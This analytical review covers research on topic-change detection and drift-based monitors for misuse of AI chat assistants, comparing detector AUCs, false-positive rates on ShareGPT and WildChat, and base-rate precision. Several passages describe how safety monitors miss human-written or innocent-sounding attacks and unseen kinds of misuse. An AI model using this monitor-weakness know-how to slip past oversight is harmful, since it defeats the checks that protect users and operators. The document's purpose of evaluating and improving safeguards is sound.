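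The prompt mattered as much as the model. GPT-4o scored 0.19 on the character chats with one prompt and 0.70 with a better one. Replacing the better prompt's structured format with ordinary sentences lowered the score to 0.64. Without the later turns, which a monitor working in real time wouldn't have, the score was 0.66.

Lee and colleagues' results also give a rare hint of how many topic changes are abrupt. Of the 210 changes that GPT-4o correctly marked, it labelled only 21 as complete changes and the rest as moves to a related topic. Nobody checked those labels by hand, but one in ten fits the impression from conversations between friends that abrupt changes are a small minority. Many of the changes it missed were probably gradual too, since it mistook them for comments, answers or developments of the old topic.

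An F1 of 0.70 may be close to the highest score possible on these chats. The overlap between Xie and colleagues' two annotators works out to an F1 of only about 0.65. A program that scored much higher would have to reproduce one annotator's habits, including choices the other annotator disagreed with.

### Ten models on joined conversations

Sinha and colleagues avoided the problem of disagreement by following the opening of one conversation with the opening of another, so they knew where the topic changed. The conversations came from TopiOCQA, a collection of questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and MSC, a collection of long-running chats between people playing characters.

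Ten language models did the task without examples or extra training. For each user message, the model had to write a short answer, mark whether the message changed the topic, and list any relevant earlier messages. At a join, the correct list is empty. The *over-carry rate* is the share of joins at which the model listed at least one earlier message.

| Model | F1 on changes, TopiOCQA | Over-carry, TopiOCQA | F1 on changes, MSC | Over-carry, MSC |
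|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.973 | 0.3% | 0.763 | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.941 | 0.6% | 0.703 | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.871 | 0.4% | 0.713 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.2% | 0.618 | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.622 | 88.2% | 0.548 | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.612 | 44.6% | 0.812 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.546 | 78.1% | 0.634 | 95.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.373 | 2.9% | 0.497 | 20.3% |
| Phi-4 | 0.367 | 0.2% | 0.486 | 24.8% |
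| Mistral 7B | 0.214 | 75.6% | 0.295 | 99.1% |

The strongest models did very well on TopiOCQA, but the top four in the table all did worse on MSC. Recognising a topic change was also a separate skill from disregarding the old topic. GPT-4o mini had the best F1 on MSC, yet it listed old messages as relevant at every join.

F1 alone doesn't show whether a model missed real changes or marked false ones. But Sinha and colleagues also published an F1 for continuing turns, and each conversation had exactly one join, so we can estimate both kinds of error. On TopiOCQA, GPT-4o found nearly all of the 625 joins but also marked about 550 other messages as topic changes. On MSC, it found nearly all of the 330 joins but wrongly marked about 400 other messages. By contrast, OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, missed about 100 joins on MSC and wrongly marked about 40 messages.

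By the same calculation, two of the weakest models often marked continuing messages in TopiOCQA as topic changes. Phi-4 did so for about 40% of them and Mistral 7B for about 90%. Sinha and colleagues, however, describe both models as reluctant to recognise a change.

Some of the false alarms may be real topic changes. The labels treat every message except the one at the join as continuing the topic, but the original conversations may contain topic changes of their own. TopiOCQA's subtitle describes it as question answering "with topic switching". On MSC, GPT-4o's extra marks come to about 20% of the continuing messages, close to the rate of topic changes in the similar chats that Xie and colleagues labelled. That could be a coincidence, and someone would have to read the messages to find out.

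Sinha and colleagues explain the lower scores on MSC differently. Small talk sounds much the same whatever the topic, while a new question about Wikipedia usually introduces new names. Both explanations could be right, but theirs better fits o3's results, because o3 mostly missed joins.

In a second version of the test, the message at the join began with a cue phrase such as "switching gears" or "on a different note". F1 on topic changes rose for every model on both collections. The gain was small for GPT-4o on TopiOCQA, from 0.695 to 0.708, and large for Llama on MSC, from 0.548 to 0.774. Users have little reason to introduce a topic change this politely to an assistant, so the scores without cue phrases are probably the better guide to real chats.

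A third version placed the topic change anywhere from the second user message to the twentieth. Most models scored lower when the change came later, and the decline was steeper for models that don't reason before answering. Sinha and colleagues report that GPT-4o missed more of the late changes.

But part of the decline may come from the scoring. When a join comes later, more continuing messages precede it, and the model could wrongly mark any of them as a topic change. If a model caught every join but wrongly marked 11% of other messages (GPT-4o's rate on TopiOCQA), its F1 would fall from about 0.90 with two continuing messages to 0.48 with twenty, even though it was no worse at recognising late changes.

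All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and the newer ones that have replaced them would probably score higher on this test. But the test would still measure how well they find joins, and the results on Dialseg711 suggest that joins are much easier to find than the topic changes people make themselves. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real users often change topic only partly, for instance by asking for something new about the same person or place.

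### What happens to the answers

Sinha and colleagues didn't measure whether carrying over irrelevant context makes answers worse. A model can list an old recipe as relevant to a cover letter and still write a good letter.

Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this. They had four models answer the follow-ups in their 350 conversations with different amounts of the earlier conversation available, and GPT-5 judged which answers were better. The researchers counted small gaps in its preferences as draws. Three of the four models did about as well on quality, or better, when one-sentence summaries replaced the full text of the assistant's earlier replies. The same was true when the models had only the latest exchange. All four did clearly worse with no history at all.

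An assistant may not need to find topic changes precisely. If a summary of the old topic is usually enough, it can keep short summaries of everything and lose little by not knowing where one topic ended. When a message made sense on its own, assistants answered it about as well without seeing their earlier replies as with them.

Keeping old replies in full can do harm. Huang and colleagues used another model to look for "context pollution", their term for something from an earlier reply wrongly carrying over into a new one. The model flagged 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. The researchers checked only some of these cases themselves.

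In one example, a programmer asked for a function that divides a table of testimonies into segments. Three messages later, the programmer asked for a different function, to work on a single text. The model more or less rewrote the first function when it was given the full history, but wrote the requested one when it was given summaries instead.

To test whether conversation length alone causes such faults, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, taken from Wikipedia or random code. All 96 faults they retested disappeared. This suggests that length wasn't the main cause, though the result is less surprising than it sounds, because an error can't carry over from a reply that has been removed.

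Both of the programmer's functions split text into segments. In most of the published examples, the new request resembles the old one, so the examples are better evidence about new requests on the same topic than about abrupt topic changes.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *KnowMT-Bench*, tested an abrupt topic change directly. Their benchmark has 801 questions about medicine, finance and law, each at the end of a short series of related questions. For this test, they put an unrelated question at the start of each series and measured the final answers of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model.

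They scored the answers with two versions of F1. The factual score combines the share of an answer's statements that the reference answer supports with the share of the reference's facts that the answer covers. The hallucination score does the same for contradictions. The unrelated question raised the factual score from 17.68% to 20.48% and the hallucination score from 3.82% to 4.81%. When the model otherwise got only the final question, adding an unrelated one before it barely changed either score.

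The answers therefore contained more correct information and more errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that models answer more cautiously in longer conversations, and that the unrelated question disrupts this caution. This explanation is speculative, and the result comes from one small model, with no significance test for this comparison. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that a change of topic simply makes answers worse.

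They also tested GPT-4o on 85 questions that it could answer well on its own, varying the text just before each question. Errors related to the question harmed its answers more than unrelated text did, whether or not that text was correct. An abrupt topic change that the model misses is probably less of a problem for the user than a mistake about the current topic.

### How much error remains

A labelling mistake can do more harm in a monitor, because the monitor may act against a user. Even a monitor that only had to report topic changes, not judge misuse, would often be wrong. On the character chats, Lee and colleagues' method wrongly marked 76 of the 1,149 turns that continued the topic (6.6%) as topic changes. At that rate, if the errors were independent, it would report at least one topic change in about 29% of conversations with five follow-ups that all stayed on topic.

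For GPT-4o on the TopiOCQA conversations, the corresponding figure is about 43%, although some of its extra marks may have been correct. For o3, it is at most about 3%, but only on questions about Wikipedia with an artificial join, and o3 missed nearly a third of the joins in small talk. Better models should reduce these errors, but they can't settle cases where careful readers disagree.

The errors matter less when software counts topic changes across many conversations, because false alarms and misses partly cancel out. Lee and colleagues' method missed a third of the changes in the character chats, but its total of 286 was only 9% below the annotators' 315. Software like this could therefore roughly estimate the missing count of topic changes in chats with AI, if someone first checked it against a hand-labelled sample. The errors don't cancel out for a monitor, because it has to judge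 one conversation at a time.

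## How do similarity heuristics work, and what do they measure?

A similarity heuristic checks whether two embeddings are further apart than some threshold. This avoids the hardest part of recognising topic changes, which is deciding where one topic ends and the next begins. The designer still has to choose which two embeddings to compare, and that choice affects which innocent conversations the heuristic flags.

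### Three designs

The simplest design measures from the opening of the conversation. If $e_t$ is the embedding of the user's message number $t$, the drift score is

$$D_{\text{opening}}(t)=1-\cos(e_1,e_t)$$

A monitor can instead compare each message with the one before it:

$$D_{\text{neighbours}}(t)=1-\cos(e_{t-1},e_t)$$

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used this score and a few others to study when AI models abandon a correct answer under pressure. Large jumps between neighbouring prompts were associated with a higher risk of a wrong answer, while a high running total of jumps was associated with a lower risk. Neither result is about misuse. The follow-up prompts came from templates for eight kinds of pressure, such as an appeal to experts, so the jumps partly reflect which template came next.

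*HoloAegis* keeps two running averages of the conversation. The fast one mostly reflects the latest messages, and the slow one mostly reflects older ones. Each new message pulls an average towards it:

$$s_t=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}+\alpha\,\hat e_t}{\lVert(1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}+\alpha\,\hat e_t\rVert}$$

Here $\hat e_t$ is the message's embedding scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is a rate between 0 and 1, larger for the fast average. The bottom line keeps the average at length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product of the two averages:

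$$D_{\text{averages}}(t)=1-s_t^{\text{fast}}\cdot s_t^{\text{slow}}$$

### One change of subject, three results

Suppose the Sunday baker asks for a recipe, then asks about flour, then about the oven temperature. In the fourth message, the baker asks for a cover letter, and uses the remaining four messages to revise it. The topic changes abruptly once, but nothing about the chat is suspicious.

The recipe, flour and cover letter requests have the same embeddings as in the earlier example. To keep the arithmetic simple, the oven question has the same embedding as the recipe request, and every later message about the letter has the same embedding as the cover letter request. *HoloAegis* doesn't give its rates, so this example uses 0.5 for the fast average and 0.1 for the slow one.

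| Message | Embedding | From the opening | From the previous message | Between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recipe | (4, 3) | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2. Flour | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3. Oven temperature | (4, 3) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 4. Cover letter | (−3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 5. First revision | (−3, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 6. Second revision | (−3, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 7. Third revision | (−3, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
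| 8. Fourth revision | (−3, 4) | 1 | 0 | 0.44 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the opening design fires at the cover letter and keeps firing until the end. The neighbour design fires once. The running averages never reach 0.85, but with a threshold of 0.45 they would fire on the second and third revisions, well after the change. They respond faster with a higher fast rate, and at a rate of 0.9 the score would already be 0.76 at the cover letter.

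If the baker then went back to the bread, the opening score would drop to zero, while the neighbour design would flag a second topic change.

A gradual change produces a different pattern. Suppose each message turns the embedding by 15 degrees, as might happen in a chat that wanders from banana bread to political history. After six messages, the opening score is 1 and the score between the averages is 0.37, but the neighbour score stays at about 0.03 throughout. A monitor that compares each message with the opening would therefore flag the most common kind of topic change between people, while one that compares neighbouring messages would miss it.

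A reply deep in a thread can be similar to the comment it answers but not to the original post. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, uses this difference to find discussions that have moved off topic.

Some researchers add the distances up, but the total can only grow, so it partly measures how long a conversation is. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran into this problem in *PsychoPass* when they tried to distinguish successful from failed attacks by their paths through embedding space. They generated 7,525 automated attacks and got an AUC of 0.991, but successful attacks ended after 3.3 exchanges on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When they used only the first six exchanges of conversations that lasted at least that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. All the conversations were attacks, so neither figure shows that such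 paths can separate misuse from ordinary use.

### Drift as one signal among three

The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework, by Mishra and colleagues, is the most detailed published case. It measures drift from the opening, but it embeds a summary of the conversation so far instead of the latest message. How it summarises could matter a lot. If the summary behaved like a plain average of all the messages, drift in the baking chat would be only 0.08 at the cover letter and 0.51 by the last revision.

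The framework combines drift with two other signals. One tracks how much the assistant has revealed about particular people, organisations and places, with more weight on sensitive details. The other tracks whether the assistant has been refusing less often over the last six turns (the paper counts a message and its reply as one turn). With the default weights, the combined score is

$$0.35\times\frac{D}{2}+0.45\times A+0.20\times R$$

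where $D$ is drift, $A$ is accumulated information and $R$ is the refusal signal. Halving $D$ puts it on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the others. $R$ is 0.5 when the assistant refuses at a steady rate.

For an assistant that reveals nothing sensitive and refuses at a steady rate, a drift of 1 gives a combined score of 0.175 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.275. The default warning level for that score is 0.45, so a jump from banana bread to a cover letter wouldn't reach it. This fits the authors' description of drift as "a weak but general indicator" that shouldn't trigger an intervention by itself. But drift also has its own default warning level, 0.85, and the authors list warnings among the possible interventions. Someone using the framework's default settings could therefore end up warning users about drift alone.

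Mishra and colleagues tested the signals on sessions with eight user messages each. They matched the innocent sessions to the attacks by topic and scored 240 sessions they had kept out of training.

| Signals used | AUC |
|---|---|
| All three, default weights | 0.598 |
| Drift alone | 0.553 |
| All three except drift | 0.672 |

The default mix was only a little better than guessing, and it did better without drift. The confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't firm evidence that drift does harm, but there is no evidence here that it helps.

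The 0.553 averages very different results. For two of the three kinds of attack, drift alone separated attacks from innocent sessions almost perfectly (AUCs of 0.99 and 1.00). For the third, which involved gathering facts about a person, the AUC was 0, meaning every innocent session had a higher drift score than every attack. The innocent sessions in that group were about famous people such as Marie Curie. Software built all these sessions from a small set of templates, and AUCs of exactly 0 and 1 probably reflect the templates more than any general property of drift.

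The researchers later searched for better weights on a larger set of sessions with five kinds of attack. The best mix had an AUC of 0.784, with a weight of 0.95 on refusals, 0.05 on accumulated information and zero on drift. They also report keeping every weight at 0.05 or more, which contradicts the zero for drift. Rounding doesn't explain this, because the other two weights already add up to 1. Either the minimum didn't apply to drift or one of the reported weights is wrong. In both cases, drift contributed little or nothing to the best weighted sum.

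In another test, the default mix did far worse than guessing. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 attacks with 132 ordinary ShareGPT conversations, all with three user messages, and the AUC was 0.083. The ordinary conversations nearly always scored as more dangerous than the attacks. They explain that drift "responds to topical diversity rather than harmful content".

I think that explanation is incomplete. In a very similar test with 222 ShareGPT conversations, drift alone had an AUC of 0.616, slightly better than guessing, while the mix had an AUC of 0.063. So something else must have pulled the mix down, most likely the accumulated information signal, since ordinary conversations mention plenty of names and places. Drift does respond to variety, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason for this failure.

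### How unusual is a drift of 0.85?

The framework's drift warning level can be compared with drift in ordinary conversation. In *Empathy as Predictive Misalignment Tolerance*, Arman (2026) inserted noise turns into dialogues from DailyDialog, a public collection of everyday conversations, to test ways of repairing the dialogues. As a preliminary check, Arman measured how far each turn was from the first two turns of its dialogue. Ordinary turns had an average drift of 0.698 (standard deviation 0.165), and noise turns averaged 0.879 (standard deviation 0.103).

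A level of 0.85 is (0.85 − 0.698) / 0.165 = 0.92 standard deviations above the ordinary average. If the scores are normally distributed, about 18% of ordinary turns and about 61% of noise turns would exceed it. That assumption seems reasonable here because it implies an AUC of 0.82 for telling the two kinds of turn apart, close to the 0.828 Arman reports.

This comparison only works if both numbers are on the same scale. Some researchers halve the drift score so that it runs from 0 to 1. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, does this, so a score of 0.5 there means that two embeddings are at right angles. Arman's scores are plain cosine distances, which run from 0 to 2. Mishra and colleagues don't say which scale their 0.85 uses, but it is almost certainly the plain one. On the halved scale, 0.85 would require a cosine similarity of −0.7, which ordinary text rarely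 produces. The same table of defaults gives the refusal signal a warning level of 0.35. On the 0-to-1 scale, a steady refusal rate already gives 0.5, so that warning would be on nearly all the time.

The scales match, but the encoders (the models that produce the embeddings) may not. Mishra and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, while Arman used an unnamed model from the same broad family. Other measurements show that using a different encoder could make a large difference.

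*Using Semantic Uncertainty to Estimate Transition Relevance in Turn-taking* (2026) compared short phrases with paraphrases and with unrelated phrases, using 78 examples. Even the unrelated phrases had an average similarity of 0.654, or a drift of about 0.35. *ConvoDrift* (2026) measured the effect of having a model rewrite one text several times in different tones, which should barely change the meaning.

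| What the researchers compared | Average drift |
|---|---|
| Rewrites of a text and its starting version (*ConvoDrift*) | 0.11 |
| Short phrases and their paraphrases (*Using Semantic Uncertainty*) | 0.14 |
| Short phrases and unrelated ones (*Using Semantic Uncertainty*) | 0.35 |
| Ordinary dialogue turns and the opening (Arman) | 0.70 |
| Noise turns and the opening (Arman) | 0.88 |

A threshold means little unless the encoder is named. The measured distance between unrelated phrases in one study is only half the distance between ordinary turns of the same dialogue in another. The studies used different texts as well as different encoders, so the encoders may not explain the whole difference. But a threshold of 0.85 might never flag anything with the encoder from the study of short phrases, while with Arman's encoder it would flag nearly one ordinary turn in five.

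The 18% is also a rate for single turns in dialogues between people. The framework's summaries probably move away from the opening more slowly than single turns do, which would lower the rate. So the 18% is a reason to be cautious about the default setting, but not an estimate of how many AI users that setting would flag.

Arman first tried comparing each turn with a running summary of the dialogue, which worked worse. The average distance was already 0.6 to 0.8 before any noise was added, because people routinely bring in side topics and follow-up questions. The software therefore flagged most turns at any reasonable threshold.

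### The case for drift signals

Drift takes little time to compute. *HoloAegis* needs about 10 milliseconds to embed a message on a modest graphics processor, and comparing two embeddings takes almost no time. But a careless implementation can be slow. Mishra and colleagues' three signals together took 73 milliseconds per turn in sessions of eight turns, but 1.7 seconds per turn in sessions of 128, because the software reprocessed the whole conversation each time. By comparison, Llama Guard 3, a small AI model trained to spot unsafe conversations, processed an entire eight-turn session in 84 milliseconds.

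A drift score also needs no list of forbidden subjects and works with any assistant, so in principle it could respond to a kind of misuse nobody has thought of yet.

The strongest argument for similarity heuristics is that a weak signal can still be useful alongside others. In *HoloAegis*, a classifier that used the fast and slow averages detected attacks in 496 conversations with an AUC of 0.730, compared with 0.684 for a single running average and 0.656 for the last message alone. The confidence intervals overlap, and the paper describes the result as promising but not decisive.

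Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network on drift, the other two signals and several further measurements, such as the length of each reply. It reached an AUC of 0.919 on human-written attacks that were not in its training data, which is much better than the weighted sum. A network can learn, for example, that a rise in drift matters only when another measurement is rising too. But the researchers did not test the network without drift, so it is not known how much of the improvement is due to it.

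Other designers also treat drift as a reason to look closer. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) measures how far a chatbot's replies drift from a model reply. Replies with high drift get further checks instead of being blocked, because legitimate replies vary too.

### Distance is not harm

Cosine similarity doesn't measure harm. Any subject at right angles to the recipe, whether homework or a crime, would get the same score as the cover letter. A high score is evidence of misuse only if it is more common in conversations involving misuse than in innocent ones.

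Harmful requests can also stay on one topic.

The score doesn't measure topic very precisely either, since vague follow-ups and changes of language can raise it even when the subject stays the same. It may also be higher when the monitor embeds only the user's messages rather than both sides, because people moved further from the opening context than the AI did in the voice conversations that *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) analysed.

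One alternative is to measure closeness to known harm instead of distance from the opening. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) compares messages in a conversation with stored examples and subtracts one similarity from another. Its developers say the subtraction makes a threshold carry over better between encoders, because it largely cancels out an encoder's general tendency to give high similarities. Although a cover letter is far from the recipe, it should also be far from any known attack.

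The main method in *HoloAegis* similarly compares each text with typical safe and unsafe ones. It recognised toxic messages very well, with an AUC of 0.96. But its AUC was only 0.63 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. WildGuard, a much larger model that classifies the text directly, scored 0.98 on the same test. Embeddings can place an innocent question close to a harmful one just because the two use similar words.

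## How many innocent conversations do such detectors flag?

In published tests, detectors that score whole conversations have flagged anywhere from none to all of the innocent ones. The result depends heavily on the threshold and on which innocent conversations the researchers used. Nobody appears to have tested a pure topic-change rule on a large set of real chats. In the closest test, which was small, a detector that used drift alone flagged 64% of innocent conversations.

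### The ShareGPT test

Mishra and colleagues tested their framework on about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations with 2 to 16 user messages each. They removed conversations that contained known unsafe keywords and treated the rest as innocent. For each detector, they aimed for a threshold that would catch 90% of the misuse in their benchmark, a set of software-generated sessions. Then they counted how many ShareGPT conversations exceeded the threshold.

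One detector, the small neural network that combines drift with the framework's other measurements, flagged 11.6% of the conversations with a threshold from the original benchmark. It flagged 20.0% with a threshold from a version of the benchmark that an AI model had reworded. After the researchers retrained the network to rely less on features specific to one kind of misuse, it flagged none with either threshold.

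Those figures come from the paper's text, but a table in the same paper gives different ones for the original benchmark. When the researchers later extended the benchmark from three kinds of misuse to five, trained both networks on it and set the thresholds the same way, the results were much worse.

| Benchmark that set the threshold | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Original, three kinds of misuse | 11.6% in the text, 0% in the table | 0% in the text, 60% in the table |
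| Reworded, three kinds | 20% | 0% |
| Reworded, five kinds | 80% | 100% |

According to a note under the table, the threshold fell in a range where many ShareGPT conversations scored, so the 60% doesn't look like a misprint.

Mishra and colleagues recommend instead setting the threshold by first deciding how many ShareGPT conversations the monitor may flag. For the retrained network and the five-kind benchmark, this moved the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492, and the false positive rate fell from 100% to zero. All of the roughly 1,000 conversations must therefore have scored between those two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1. With scores this close together, a small change in how people chat could make such a monitor flag every conversation.

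The higher threshold reportedly caught all the misuse in the test sessions, compared with 90% for the lower one. A higher threshold can't catch more misuse than a lower one in the same sessions, so the 90% is probably the researchers' target rather than a measured result.

### Why zero isn't enough

The researchers chose the recommended method's threshold using the same conversations on which they then reported no false flags. A fair test would use new conversations. The sample is also small for this purpose. Even if the true false positive rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no flags in 1,000 conversations.

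ShareGPT is also an easy test, because people chose to share those chats and the keyword filter may have removed many of the innocent conversations that a monitor would be most likely to flag by mistake, such as a nurse's questions about overdoses. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured false positives on companies' own logs or on tutoring conversations.

A detector can also avoid false flags by flagging almost nothing. The framework's weighted sum flagged none of the ShareGPT conversations either, although it was barely better than guessing on the benchmark. The paper lists the weighted sum's thresholds as 0.994 and 0.643, the same as the first network's. To reach 0.994, the weighted sum would need a drift of about 1.97 out of 2, even with the other two signals at their maximum. 90% of the misuse is unlikely to have scored that high, so the researchers may have applied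 the network's thresholds to the weighted sum by mistake. In an earlier sample, the weighted sum flagged all 120 ShareGPT conversations with a threshold of 0.018, taken from the CoSafe test conversations.

The first network had a similar problem with attacks written by people. At its benchmark threshold, it flagged only 1.8% of 222 innocent ShareGPT conversations, but it caught 20.7% of 750 human-written attacks, far below the intended 90%. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the attacks, the network flagged 16.2% of the innocent conversations, and the retrained version flagged 15.3%.

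The networks also did poorly on kinds of misuse that weren't in their training data. The researchers tested the first network on each of the three original kinds in turn, after training it on the other two. The AUC was 1.00 for the kind in which the assistant gradually refuses less, but 0.45 and 0.00 for the other two. In the tests on those two kinds, the network flagged every innocent session at the thresholds set in training.

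Training on more kinds of misuse helped somewhat. When the retrained version learned from four kinds and was tested on the fifth, its AUC ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 and averaged 0.65, so Mishra and colleagues don't present it as a general detector. These results weaken the argument that a drift signal could catch misuse nobody has thought of yet, at least when a network is trained to use that signal.

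### Drift on its own

The 222 ShareGPT conversations also provide the closest available test of a similarity heuristic on real chats. Each had three user messages, like the human-written attacks. To catch 90% of the attacks using drift alone, the detector needed a threshold so low that it also flagged 143 of the innocent conversations (64.4%). An attack was about 1.4 times as likely to be flagged as an innocent chat. Drift alone did no better on the synthetic benchmark, where it flagged two-thirds of the innocent sessions.

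Nobody checked whether the 222 conversations changed topic, so this wasn't a test of a topic-change rule. Most of them probably didn't, at least not abruptly. Suh and Chang's labels imply that at most 26% of ShareGPT conversations with follow-ups contain a completely new request. If that holds for these 222, at least three in five of the false flags were in conversations without one. Drift in those conversations could come from gradual topic changes, vague follow-ups or wording.

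A rule that recognised completely new requests perfectly would flag fewer people, but still many. Suh and Chang found such requests in 14.2% of WildChat conversations, including those with only one exchange. Most of these conversations are presumably innocent, so the rule would flag roughly one innocent conversation in seven.

Mishra and colleagues don't report how many ordinary chats exceed the framework's default drift warning level.

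### From tidy chats to real ones

The largest measured gap in flag rates between two sets of innocent conversations comes from a different sort of detector. Sheta, Masoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, first tested it on 183 innocent chats written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. The threshold that best separated these chats from 537 human-written attacks flagged 8.7% of the chats. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of 2,000 WildChat conversations, and the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.76.

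The detector computes a *gradient*, which describes how a model's internal numbers would have to change to make a particular reply more likely. It does this for a reply that starts by agreeing to the user's request, then measures the gradient's cosine similarity to an average gradient from known unsafe requests. It doesn't compare turns with each other, so changing the subject doesn't in itself raise the score. The study therefore provides evidence about setting thresholds but doesn't show how often topic changes cause false flags.

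Some of the WildChat conversations weren't innocent. The researchers looked through the sample and found known attack templates and people testing the assistant's safety through role-play. They kept these because real traffic contains them. They don't say how many they found, but it would take a great many to change the result. If a tenth of the sample were adversarial and the detector flagged all of it, the detector would still have flagged about 90% of the other 1,800 conversations.

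Length complicates the comparison more seriously. Most of the synthetic chats had two user messages, while the WildChat sample matched the longer attacks in length. The detector scored each stretch of up to three user messages and kept the highest score, so long conversations had more chances to exceed the threshold. But the false positive rate also rose, from 15.3% on the synthetic chats to about 91% on WildChat, in a version that scored each whole conversation only once. Extra chances therefore can't be the main explanation, though long texts may score differently for other reasons.

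A better threshold solves only part of the problem. When Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged 10% of the WildChat conversations, the three-message version of the detector caught 40% of the attacks, while a version that scored one message at a time caught 51%.

That last result goes against the usual argument for monitoring whole conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the detector did worse when it scored more of the conversation at once. The researchers suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, scoring the whole conversation worked best, although no option worked well.

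| Text scored at once | AUC with Llama | AUC with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| One user message | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Three user messages | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Seven user messages | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| All user messages | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Thresholds didn't carry over between the models either. When applied to Qwen, the threshold chosen for Llama using synthetic chats flagged between 39% and 83% of the WildChat conversations, depending on how much text the detector scored at once.

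The kind of attack affected the results as much as the choice of innocent examples did. On 149 successful software-generated attacks, the one-message version on Llama did no better than guessing. The three-message version had an AUC of 0.31, so it usually scored ordinary WildChat conversations higher than the attacks. Lowering the threshold to catch these attacks would flag most innocent users first.

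### A low rate on real chats

A detector can have a low false positive rate on real chats. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) tests one that searches the user's messages for phrases typical of attempts to override an assistant's instructions. The score starts from the most suspicious message and rises if other messages also match, especially if they match different categories. The detector flagged 121 of 10,066 innocent conversations (1.2%) and caught 90.8% of 588 attacks.

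The innocent conversations included 10,000 from WildChat, each with at least three user messages. The detector wrongly flagged 121 of these and none of the other innocent conversations. The flagged conversations included role-play, stories with authority figures and ordinary discussion of what AI can do. Someone who asked for a banana bread recipe and then a cover letter would not be flagged, because the detector does not take the subject into account.

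The detector also raises its score when several messages in a row are nearly identical, because attackers often retry failed requests. A similarity heuristic, by contrast, flags consecutive messages that are very different from each other.

The test was easier than real use in two ways. Corll kept only WildChat conversations in which every message had passed a toxicity check, which probably removed some harmless but crude ones. The attacks were also assembled from sentences chosen to fit the detector's categories. The detector caught none of the attacks in two other collections that used innocent-sounding wording. A low false positive rate is much easier to achieve when a detector only has to recognise certain phrases.

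### When misuse is rare

Whether even a 1.2% false positive rate is low enough depends on how common misuse is. Suppose a service has a million conversations, one in a thousand is misuse, and a detector catches 90% of that misuse. The detector then flags 900 of the 1,000 cases of misuse. At a false positive rate of 11.6%, it also flags 115,884 of the 999,000 innocent conversations. Only 900 of its 116,784 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.8%.

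In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $c$ the share of misuse caught and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)f}$$

This table keeps the base rate at one in a thousand and the share caught at 90%:

| False positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 47% |
| 1.2% (about the rate in Corll's test) | 11,988 | 7% |
| 11.6% (first network, in the text of the paper) | 115,884 | 0.8% |
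| 64.4% (drift alone, 222 conversations) | 643,356 | 0.1% |

For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. A test on 1,000 conversations can't establish a rate that low. Even with no false flags, a test would need about 3,000 conversations to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

On a test set in which 5.5% of the conversations were attacks, Corll reports a precision of 81.5% for the phrase detector and treats this as evidence that the phrases are specific enough for real use. If only one conversation in a thousand were an attack, about 7% of the conversations the same detector flagged would be attacks.

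The true rate of misuse is unknown and depends on what counts as misuse. Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English WildChat conversations for ones that escalated according to moderation labels, and found 59, or about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 0.2% of the conversations flagged by a detector with an 11.6% false positive rate would be misuse. If a broader definition of misuse covered one conversation in a hundred, that share would be about 7%.

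### Rates for deployed classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published some rates for classifiers on its own services. These classifiers check the content of a request or answer, not whether the topic has changed, so their rates show what a working safeguard can achieve but not how a similarity heuristic would perform.

The lowest rates are for classifiers that cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the final system from *Constitutional Classifiers++* on real Claude traffic throughout December 2025 as a *shadow deployment*, a trial run alongside the live service. It marked 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. A first check that used little compute sent about 5.5% of traffic to a more careful second check.

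The 0.05% is a share of all queries, including any actual misuse, so the false positive rate per query is at most about 0.05%. The rate per conversation depends on how long conversations are. If they averaged six user messages, at most 0.3% of them would contain a refusal, however the refusals were spread.

Cunningham and colleagues also give some evidence that real public chats are useful for setting thresholds. They tuned two of their other systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries, and these systems refused 0.073% and 0.038% of Anthropic's own traffic. This change is far smaller than the jump from 8.7% to 90.9% when Sheta and colleagues moved from synthetic chats to real ones.

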